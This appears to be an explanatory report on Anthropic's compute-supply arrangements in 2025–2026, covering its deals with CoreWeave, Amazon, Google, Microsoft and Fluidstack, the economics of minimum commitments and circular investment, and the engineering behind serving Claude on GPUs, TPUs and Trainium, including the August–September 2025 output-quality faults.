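# Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with CoreWeave and its use of several compute suppliers, 2025–2026

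## What an AI company rents, and from whom

On 10 April 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement to run computing work for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. CoreWeave (2026) wrote that it was joining Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of infrastructure partners", which already included Amazon and Google. Why does an AI company keep adding suppliers, and what are the disadvantages?

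Anthropic is based in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2026), it was founded in 2021 and is led by the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before a planned sale of shares on the Nasdaq. This legal form requires the company to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board.

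Anthropic earns its money by selling access to Claude. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Because sales have grown so fast, Anthropic often quotes its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews account quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two.

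A company's run rate can far exceed its actual revenue. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves about $4.7 billion for January to March, or less than $19 billion a year at that pace. Most of the gap comes from growth, because the run rate is based only on the latest weeks, when revenue was much higher than in January.

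### Training and inference

Anthropic rents compute, which consists of chips, the power to run them and the data-centre space that houses them. It needs compute for training, which means making a model, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A supplier has to meet very different requirements for each.

Training gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model as the model works through an enormous body of text. One chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work. Models such as Claude need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of the strain that training puts on power grids. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. Then all the chips stop and exchange their results, and the next round starts from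 the combined update. No chip can start that round until the exchange is over (*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, 2026), so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells) might draw 35 megawatts of electricity while the chips compute and 7 megawatts while they communicate. The cycle repeats every few seconds.

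For training, a developer wants a large block of chips with very fast links between them for a long time. The chips don't all have to be on one site. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* also covers single jobs that run across several data-centre campuses. But the campuses then have to stay synchronized, so a delay at one delays them all.

In inference, a group of chips holding a copy of the model answers one user's request and then moves on to the next. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) models training as a repeating cycle and inference as a series of phases that each user request triggers. Because requests don't depend on each other, the company can put copies of the model in many data centres, with different owners, and send each request wherever there is room. It needs enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day.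 It also needs the service to stay up, because a customer notices at once when a coding assistant stops working, whereas engineers can restart an interrupted training run from its last saved state.

An extra supplier can therefore help a company with inference even if it has only modest capacity in scattered places, provided the model already runs on its chips. It can help with a large training run only if it offers a large block of connected capacity.

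### Three kinds of chip

Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it trained and ran Claude on three kinds of accelerator: Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

The GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as a chip for drawing images in video games. Nvidia sells its GPUs to many data-centre owners, so a customer can rent them from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a much smaller cloud company. Rival chipmaker AMD also sells GPUs, and Forlini lists AMD's GPUs among the chips that Anthropic's software can assign work to.

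Google developed the TPU, or tensor processing unit, for its own use and also rents it out through its cloud. The chip company Broadcom works with Google on each new generation, according to DataCenterNews. Google is no longer the only possible supplier of TPU capacity. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) found in the prospectus that Anthropic has committed to buy more of it from a group of providers that includes Google.

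Trainium is Amazon's own accelerator, which customers rent through Amazon's cloud, AWS. Anthropic uses the chip for inference as well as training, though the name suggests only training.

An AI company's choice of chip largely determines which clouds it can rent from. A company whose models run on Nvidia GPUs can switch clouds without changing chips, while one that has tuned its software for Trainium has to rent from Amazon. Anthropic uses both, along with Google's TPUs, and gives two reasons: it can match each piece of work to the chip that suits it best, and its customers get a more resilient service. Using three kinds of chip also gives it more sources of supply when chips are scarce, though this is not one of its stated reasons. The drawback is that engineers have to make the same model run well on each kind.

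### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

The companies that rent out accelerators fall roughly into two groups. The first is the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies, here Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also rent out storage, databases and ordinary processors to businesses of every kind. All three supply Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and offer AI products of their own. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

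Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. They offer a narrower range of services, which may be enough for a customer that needs little besides many GPUs.

CoreWeave started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and used GPUs to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by doing calculations for its network. It turned to renting out GPUs in 2019, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026), and listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2025. In February 2026 it had more than 43 data centres with a total capacity of about 850 megawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *CoreWeave inks multiyear cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026). CoreWeave gives its largest customers whole clusters to themselves, whereas cloud companies usually run several customers' work on the same machines. By its own count, nine of the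 ten leading providers of AI models used its platform once Anthropic had signed, so Anthropic now shares this supplier with most of its competitors, including OpenAI.

### Buying capacity by the gigawatt

Large compute contracts often give their size in gigawatts (billions of watts) and leave out the number of chips. Chip designs change every year or two, while the power a site can draw depends on its grid connection and is hard to raise later. Jensen and colleagues' figure of 35 megawatts for 50,000 GPUs works out to about 700 watts each, and at that rate a gigawatt would power about 1.4 million GPUs. The true number is lower, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power and newer chips tend to draw more. Gigawatts measure only electricity, so two sites with equal power can do quite different amounts of computing if one has better chips.

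A new data centre needs land, a grid connection, buildings, cooling and chips, so customers sign years ahead. The agreement that Anthropic announced with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 covers TPU capacity expected from 2027 onwards, and Forlini found other commitments in the prospectus with start dates between 2028 and 2031. Suppliers face the same delay. In mid-2026 CoreWeave had about 3.7 gigawatts of power under contract and 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. Headline figures in gigawatts usually describe future capacity. Chips are harder to get at short notice. In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", according to Gerut (2026), *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*.

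A supplier that spends billions before it receives any rent wants some assurance that it will be paid, so it usually requires a minimum commitment, a sum the customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner, Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft set minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036. If its spending with Amazon or Google falls short of the minimum, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

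Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If a data centre opens late, Anthropic gets the chips later and also pays later.

Zinner contrasts the three clouds with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which also rents GPUs to Anthropic but under looser contracts. After a first period that ends in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is free to leave but could also lose the GPUs. The total that Anthropic disclosed for these contracts is therefore a maximum, while the Amazon figure is a minimum, and adding the two would give a number with no clear meaning.

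A supplier counts a customer's commitment as backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, published through Business Wire, CoreWeave included in its backlog the amounts it expected to earn under committed contracts if it delivered the capacity and kept the service available. A year later the backlog was about $132.5 billion, against quarterly revenue of $3.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). At that pace CoreWeave would need nine years to earn it all. To earn it sooner, CoreWeave has to build more capacity, and its customers have to be able to pay when their bills are due.

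### A fixed bill when demand moves

An example with invented numbers shows how a minimum commitment affects the customer. Suppose a company pays a fixed $60 million a month for enough capacity to do 100 units of work. It plans to sell 80 units at $1 million each. If it needs more than 100, it can rent extra capacity at short notice for $1.2 million a unit, twice the contract rate.

| Customers' demand in the month | Revenue ($m) | Bill for compute ($m) | Left over ($m) |
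|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 80 units (the plan) | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 units | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 130 units, with 30 turned away | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 130 units, with 30 served at short notice | 130 | 96 | 34 |

Because the bill is fixed, modest changes in demand have large effects on what the company keeps. If demand is a quarter above plan, that amount doubles. If demand is three-eighths below plan, the company loses money. It breaks even at 60 units. Above 100 units, more demand no longer helps, because the company must either turn customers away or serve them at a loss of $200,000 a unit. It may well accept that loss if those customers would otherwise go to a rival and stay there.

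The terms of the contract matter as much as the price. Suppose the company could cancel half of its capacity on 90 days' notice. If demand fell to 50 units, it would lose $10 million a month for three months. After that, its bill would drop to $30 million and it would again keep $20 million a month. Suppliers would probably charge more for such a clause. The example leaves out that a real AI developer can use idle inference capacity for training and research, though this brings in no money at the time.

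Anthropic faces the risk in the first row of the table. Its compute commitments run for years, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, a mismatch that Kahn considers central to the company's finances. Anthropic has responded by offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which passes part of its commitment on to them. In 2026, though, the unexpected expense came from the risk at the other end of the table. Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, and about $5 billion of short-term compute helped push it into an operating loss in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

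## To the end of 2025: from one main cloud to three chip families

Anthropic was renting computing capacity from both Amazon and Google by 2023, well before the shortages of 2026. In the autumn of 2025 it greatly expanded both arrangements and added Microsoft and a data-centre developer, Fluidstack.

### Google first, then Amazon

Amazon says Anthropic has been a customer of its cloud, AWS, since 2021. But Google combined an investment in Anthropic with a cloud supply deal before Amazon did. In early 2023, Google invested $300 million for a reported 10% stake and became Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider" (Meyer, 2023, *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*).

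In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and AWS became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads". Anthropic planned to run most of its work there and to build future models on Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip. Amazon wrote only that Anthropic would use its chips, but Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* added that it would use them "in addition to existing solutions", which left room for Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

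Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The investments could convert into non-voting shares, and the supply agreement was not exclusive.

In November 2024 Amazon promised another $4 billion, which brought its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its "primary cloud and training partner". The engineering ties also grew closer, as Anthropic's staff began writing kernels, the small programs that control a chip's arithmetic directly, for Trainium. They also contributed to Neuron, the software that runs on it, and advised the designers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit. Amazon got a demanding customer's help in improving its chip and Anthropic gained some say over future versions, but the software Anthropic worked on is of little use on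 other companies' hardware.

Google also kept investing. By March 2025 it owned 14% of Anthropic and had put in more than $3 billion, with another $750 million due that September, as Data Center Dynamics reported from court documents. Its agreement with Anthropic capped the stake at 15% and gave it no votes, board seats or board observers. Anthropic was already using a version of the TPU to serve Claude, and the capacity it rented from Google also included Nvidia chips, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Anthropic therefore had experience with all three chip families before the large contracts of 2025.

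### Four announcements in four weeks

Between 23 October and 18 November 2025, Anthropic and its suppliers made four announcements about capacity. The table lists the terms as the companies described them at the time.

| Date in 2025 | Supplier | Chip | Capacity | Sum | Start | New investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Google | TPU | Up to 1 million chips, well over 1 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | 2026 | None announced |
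| 29 October | Amazon (Project Rainier) | Trainium2 | Nearly 500,000 chips, with over 1 million expected by year-end | Not disclosed | Already running | None announced |
| 12 November | Fluidstack | Not disclosed | "Gigawatts", with no exact figure | $50 billion | During 2026 | None announced |
| 18 November | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion for Microsoft's cloud | Not disclosed | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia |

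Project Rainier was the oldest of these. Amazon had announced it in 2024 as a very large cluster of Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic was already using it when it opened. According to Amazon, it offered more than five times the computing power that Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. Its layout is designed for training, during which chips stop every few seconds to exchange results. Four servers of 16 chips each form an UltraServer, so half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers. The 64 chips in each UltraServer exchange data over dedicated high-speed links, and a separate network connects the UltraServers within and between data centres.

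Accounts differ on where the chips are. SiliconANGLE (2025) put nearly all of them in seven buildings on an $11 billion campus in Indiana. Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) describes a cluster spread over several data centres in the United States, which matches Amazon's own account. The distance between chips affects how well the cluster suits a single large training run, because chips that are farther apart are harder to keep synchronised. Amazon planned to keep building in Indiana, where the full site would have 30 buildings and draw up to 2.2 gigawatts, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*.

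The $11 billion is the cost of building the campus. Amazon hasn't published what Anthropic pays to use it. Amazon intended the cluster for inference as well as training. It expected Claude to run on more than a million Trainium2 chips for both purposes by the end of 2025, and later reported that it did.

Six days before Rainier opened, Anthropic had announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) called this the largest expansion of Anthropic's TPU use so far and said the chips would both train and serve Claude. People who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg put the price in the "high tens of billions of dollars" (*Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal*, 2025). A million TPUs and a million Trainium2 chips aren't equal amounts of compute, because the two chips work at different speeds. The TPU figure was also a maximum, and Anthropic did not disclose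 how much it had to buy.

On 12 November Anthropic (2025) announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. Fluidstack, a British company, would build them to suit Anthropic's workloads. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first large build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google.

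Anthropic did not name any chip or say over how many years it would spend the money. Fluidstack relies on other companies for sites. In notes on Fluidstack's projects, Lockwood links the Anthropic partnership to 245 megawatts that Fluidstack agreed to take from Hut 8, a data-centre company. That is about a quarter of a gigawatt, so a project measured in "gigawatts" would need several more sites of that size.

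On 18 November Anthropic (2025) announced its agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia. It committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and "to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". Its initial commitment to Nvidia systems was also for up to one gigawatt, and it is unclear whether this is the same gigawatt. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) counts them separately, with up to a gigawatt from Azure plus a similar amount. The announcement also does not specify how much capacity the $30 billion itself would buy.

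This deal added a third large cloud but not a third kind of chip, because Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs. It also started direct engineering work with Nvidia, which would tune its future chips for Anthropic's workloads while Anthropic tuned its models for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic had made a similar arrangement with Annapurna Labs a year earlier.

Microsoft gave Anthropic access to customers as well as chips. Businesses on Azure could now buy Claude through Microsoft's service, which made Claude the only leading model on sale in all three of the largest clouds. Microsoft also promised to keep offering Claude in its Copilot assistants. A large company that already buys its computing from Microsoft may find it much easier to add Claude to that contract than to take on a new supplier, so a new cloud can also bring in revenue.

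Anthropic continued to call Amazon its primary training partner and cloud provider, both when it announced the Google expansion and at the end of the November announcement. Microsoft's version of the November announcement is nearly identical but omits that line. None of the companies gave the share of Anthropic's computing that Amazon supplied, so "primary" can't be quantified.

### The reasons Anthropic gave in 2025

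When it announced the Google expansion in October, Anthropic described a "diversified approach" built on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, intended to "continue advancing Claude's capabilities while maintaining strong partnerships across the industry". It didn't explain how three kinds of chip would advance Claude further than one. It also didn't mention the two reasons it gave in April 2026, which were matching each piece of work to the best chip and making the service more resilient.

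The most likely link is the amount of compute Anthropic needed. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said that the new TPUs would help the company meet "exponentially growing demand". Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number paying at a rate of over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. Amazon told investors in October 2025 that customers had taken all of its Trainium2 capacity, according to PPC Land. This was partly because of Anthropic's own orders, as it was one of the largest of those customers. Still, a company that wanted much more compute in 2026 had good reason to look beyond Amazon.

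The companies cited price in nearly every announcement, but the evidence for their claims is weak. When Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic praised Trainium's "strong price-performance", meaning the work a chip does per dollar. A year later Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, used the same phrase to explain why Anthropic wanted more TPUs. Amazon told investors that Trainium2 was 30% to 40% better on this measure than competing options. These statements all come from a seller or from a customer announcing a deal with one. They could all be true if each chip is cheapest for a different kind of work, but none of the companies published figures that would let outsiders check them.

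Anthropic was more specific about Fluidstack, which it said it chose for its "exceptional agility" and its ability to deliver gigawatts of power quickly. Fast delivery is a reason to add a supplier even when the existing ones are cheaper, because a data centre that opens a year late cannot serve customers during that year.

### Investor, supplier, reseller and competitor

Anthropic has not publicly given independence from Amazon and Google as a reason for using several suppliers, but there is a good argument for it. Each company owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and develops AI models that compete with Claude. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, asked what advantages cloud companies might gain from their "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant". The staff did not count supplying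 chips as a separate role.

Suppose Anthropic rented only from Google. In a shortage, Google could keep its newest TPUs for its own Gemini models. It could also raise its prices or ask for a larger share of the Claude sales that pass through its cloud. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse, because moving to another cloud means waiting for capacity and rewriting software for other chips. But if Anthropic already runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, it can place its next order with Amazon, which gives Google less reason to make such demands.

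The FTC's staff found some support for these worries in the companies' internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. More than one of these partnerships limited how the AI developer could work with other clouds or companies. The cloud companies also learned a great deal about their partners' plans, and one called this information a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Readers can't tell which findings apply to Anthropic in many cases, because the staff removed names to protect business secrets. The staff presented the findings as matters to watch and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

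Britain's CMA examined whether Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that would let the CMA review the partnership as a merger. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not. Google held non-voting shares and had no board seat. It had a right to consult Anthropic's management on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, most of it technical.

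One of the CMA's grounds was that Anthropic "appears to have structured its supply arrangements" so that it would not have to rely on one company. The CMA cited Anthropic's use of both Amazon and Google for compute in 2023, its several sales channels and its range of investors.

This is the best evidence from before 2025 that Anthropic wanted to avoid dependence, since it comes from a regulator that had read internal documents. But the word "appears" suggests that the CMA inferred the purpose from the pattern of contracts, and the published decision leaves out each supplier's share of compute. Anthropic also had an interest in looking independent, because a finding of influence could have led to a longer investigation.

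Anthropic expected serious damage from losing Google even though Amazon was already its main supplier. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if a court forced Google to cut its ties with AI start-ups, according to Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*. Brown had good reason to stress the harm, since the US Justice Department had been seeking to make Google sell its stakes in such companies.

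Adding Microsoft didn't entirely solve the problem either, because it took on the same roles as Amazon and Google. Anthropic became less dependent on any one of the three, but one more competitor could now learn about its future needs. If independence was one of Anthropic's aims, the $50 billion plan with Fluidstack served it more directly than the Azure contract did, because Fluidstack announced no investment in Anthropic and its role was to build data centres.

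The protection also applies mainly to new orders, because Anthropic cannot move money it has already committed. Its prospectus later showed that much of its future spending was committed in this way.

### When the supplier is also the investor

The Microsoft and Nvidia deal drew a different criticism, that it was circular. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* describes a circular deal as one in which money flows back and forth between the parties. Here, the two companies would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic would spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, where the machines use Nvidia's chips. Two days later Bloomberg covered the deal under the headline *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025).

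Critics worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. For example, if a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's cloud, the cloud company reports $5 billion more in sales although no outside customer has bought anything. Its shareholders may take the sales as a sign that it should build more data centres. If new investors pay more for shares in the developer, the cloud company can also report a profit on its stake. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that came from revaluing its holding, which brought in no cash.

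FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for contracts that require a developer to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. They noted that this may reduce how much the cloud company stands to lose, because part of its money comes back as sales.

The criticism applies only partly to Anthropic, because Microsoft's $5 billion would cover at most a sixth of the Azure contract. Even with all of Nvidia's $10 billion added, half of the bill would have to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors, who would be risking their money on Anthropic without getting it back as revenue.

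The economist Noah Smith gives the best general reply on his blog, Noahpinion, where he compares round-tripping with vendor finance. In round-tripping, companies pass money back and forth to report sales of things nobody really needs. In vendor finance, a seller helps a customer pay for something the customer wants. General Motors, for example, lends people money to buy its cars, and few object because people want cars. Smith thinks the AI deals look more like vendor finance. His main example is Nvidia and OpenAI, where the sales run in only one direction, with OpenAI paying Nvidia for chips it needs.

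Smith's test is harder to apply to Anthropic because Microsoft both sells it computing and buys Claude for its own products. Trading in both directions doesn't make the sales false, since each side is buying something it can use.

In *Circular Sales*, AccountingTools offers more detailed tests and applies them to Anthropic's purchases from Amazon. One test is whether the customer needs the service, which Anthropic plainly does. Another is whether the price is normal, because an inflated price could hide a return on the investment. There isn't enough public information to rule that out, but the FTC's staff found that the partnerships they studied gave developers discounted computing, to varying degrees, which makes an inflated price less likely. A third test is whether the customer has to buy a fixed amount regardless of need. That alone would not make a deal circular, but it would call for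 a closer look.

*Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*, an investor's essay from before the Anthropic deal, points out that a chip company that funds its customers (vendor finance) is in effect cutting its prices to encourage more orders. Even customers with a real need might buy less if they had to pay the full price with their own money. The supplier also takes on more risk, because it loses both its investment and the future sales if the customer fails.

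Later results favour Smith's view. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone exceeded the total Microsoft and Nvidia had promised to invest, and most of that revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Some came from the cloud companies themselves, but their investments clearly did not create all of the demand.

These investments may also partly explain why Anthropic uses several suppliers. Google became its preferred cloud provider when it invested $300 million, and Amazon became its primary one when it offered up to $4 billion. Microsoft's $5 billion came with a contract for Azure. A company that raises money from several cloud providers, each expecting some of it back as orders, will end up with several suppliers even if it did not plan to diversify. The announcements do not show how much this influenced Anthropic's decisions, and this explanation does not apply to Fluidstack.

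Dario Amodei defended such deals at a conference on 3 December 2025. He said the supplier pays part of the cost up front and the AI company repays it as its revenue grows. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but warned that a company could overextend itself if it made so many deals that it would need $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. He said Anthropic had made some circular deals, though on a smaller scale than others.

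Anthropic's Fluidstack and Azure commitments alone came to $80 billion, while Amodei expected revenue to reach only $8–10 billion by the end of the year and could not say whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion a year later. Anthropic had to order its capacity for 2027 before it knew, and ordering far too much could bankrupt it. Amodei's rule was to buy only as much as Anthropic could still afford in a "10th percentile scenario", meaning an outcome worse than nine out of ten forecasts. This rule usually leaves a company with too little capacity.

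## Running one model on several kinds of chip

A new supplier adds useful capacity only if Claude runs on its chips and answers as well there as it does elsewhere. In 2024 users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a comment quoted on Willison's blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a single, unchanging file that the company loaded onto tens of thousands of "identical servers".

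By September 2025, Anthropic's service ran on all three chip families, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's engineering report on several weeks of bad answers. Anthropic said this mix gave it the capacity and geographic spread to serve users around the world, though capacity was not among the reasons it gave in April 2026.

### What engineers redo for each chip

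A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a list of calculations to do with them. Both stay the same from chip to chip, but most of the software that runs the calculations has to change.

Engineers write the calculations in a fairly general form, and a program called a compiler turns them into instructions for one type of chip. TPUs have a compiler called XLA, Trainium has Neuron, and Nvidia's GPUs use the company's CUDA software. Each compiler also rearranges the work in its own way to make it run faster. If the result is still too slow, engineers write kernels by hand, as Anthropic's staff do for Trainium, and they have to write new ones for each kind of chip.

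Chips also differ in how much memory they have. A server of 64 linked Trainium2 chips shares 6 terabytes, according to Converge Digest, or a little under 100 gigabytes per chip. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need 2 terabytes, or more than 20 of these chips, just to store the weights. It would need about half as many chips with twice the memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the model differently for each kind of chip. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but it says they occupy dozens of chips or more.

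The pieces of a divided model all work on the same reply and exchange partial results many times for every word, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Amazon's servers join 64 chips at 12.8 terabits per second, while one of Nvidia's current systems joins 72 GPUs. A way of dividing the model that keeps 64 chips busy may leave some of the 72 GPUs idle.

Chips also differ in the number formats they handle best. Claude's software calculates the probability of each possible next word in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, for example, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/16. The part of a TPU that handles these probabilities works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits. The XLA compiler can save time by switching some steps to fp32, and its default setting allows this.

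Extra precision can change which word a model scores highest. In the invented example below, a model is completing the sentence "They walked down to the …". It scores each candidate word by adding two partial scores from different chips.

| Candidate | Partial scores | Total | Partial scores rounded to one decimal | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 6.04 + 6.04 | 12.08 | 6.0 + 6.0 | 12.0 |
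| lake | 6.11 + 5.96 | 12.07 | 6.1 + 6.0 | 12.1 |

"River" ranks first with the precise arithmetic, but "lake" ranks first with the rounded arithmetic. The order reverses because the rounding happens before the addition. Rounding only the totals could have produced a tie but never a reversal. Real models do billions of these additions.

A reader would accept either word. A more serious problem arises when two steps of one calculation use different precision. Suppose one step keeps only the candidate with the highest rounded score, "lake", and the next step looks for the one with the highest precise score, "river". The first step has already discarded "river". Anthropic's engineers found a fault of roughly this kind in December 2024, when the TPU version of Claude occasionally dropped the most probable word. They added a workaround, which became important eight months later.

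Two chips won't always produce the same reply word for word, both because of these differences and because Claude picks at random among the likely words. Anthropic therefore requires equal quality on every platform rather than identical text. It has to recheck that quality is equal across every platform and configuration whenever it changes the software that serves the model.

### The faults of August and September 2025

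Between early August and mid-September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025) called the period "a very bad month in terms of model reliability". The table gives Anthropic's account of each fault. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes, which Amazon sells through its Bedrock service and Google through Vertex AI.

| Fault | Cause | Where it occurred | Dates | Requests affected | Repair |
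|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Vertex AI | From 5 August; fixed from 4 September, on Bedrock by 18 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; up to 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Corrected routing |
| Stray characters | Wrong setting on TPU servers | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs | 25 August to 2 September | Not published | Old setting restored; new test for unexpected characters |
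| Lost words | New code exposed a bug in the TPU compiler | Anthropic's own service, on TPUs | From 25–26 August; undone on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published | Old code restored, then a slower exact method |

The misrouting began while Anthropic was preparing servers that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers, and the misrouting peaked two days later.

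More people noticed the problem than the share of requests suggests. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The stray characters were easier to recognise. A setting meant to speed up the TPUs occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

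The lost words took the most work to explain. At each step Claude's software picks the next token at random from a shortlist of the most probable ones, whose probabilities add up to at least 99% or 99.9%. If the four best candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.5% and 0.4%, the shortlist at 99% is the first three. Making the shortlist requires sorting probabilities stored on many different chips, which is slow. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that could make mistakes about very unlikely tokens, where mistakes hardly matter.

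On 26 August engineers released a rewrite that they believed fixed the cause of the old rounding problem, so they also removed the December 2024 workaround. Removing it exposed a different bug. With certain combinations of model and number of simultaneous requests, the approximate method returned completely wrong results and could discard the best token.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operation ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the test code gave correct results on a CPU. Anthropic restored the old code and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. It then switched to an exact sort and did more of the steps in fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

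Anthropic needed weeks to tell the faults apart. *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, lists only two problems in the entry for 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. The log dates the Haiku 3.5 problem from 26 August to 5 September, while the engineering report puts both the start and the end a day earlier.

### Why the tests missed them

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a stray token early in an answer may not spoil the result.

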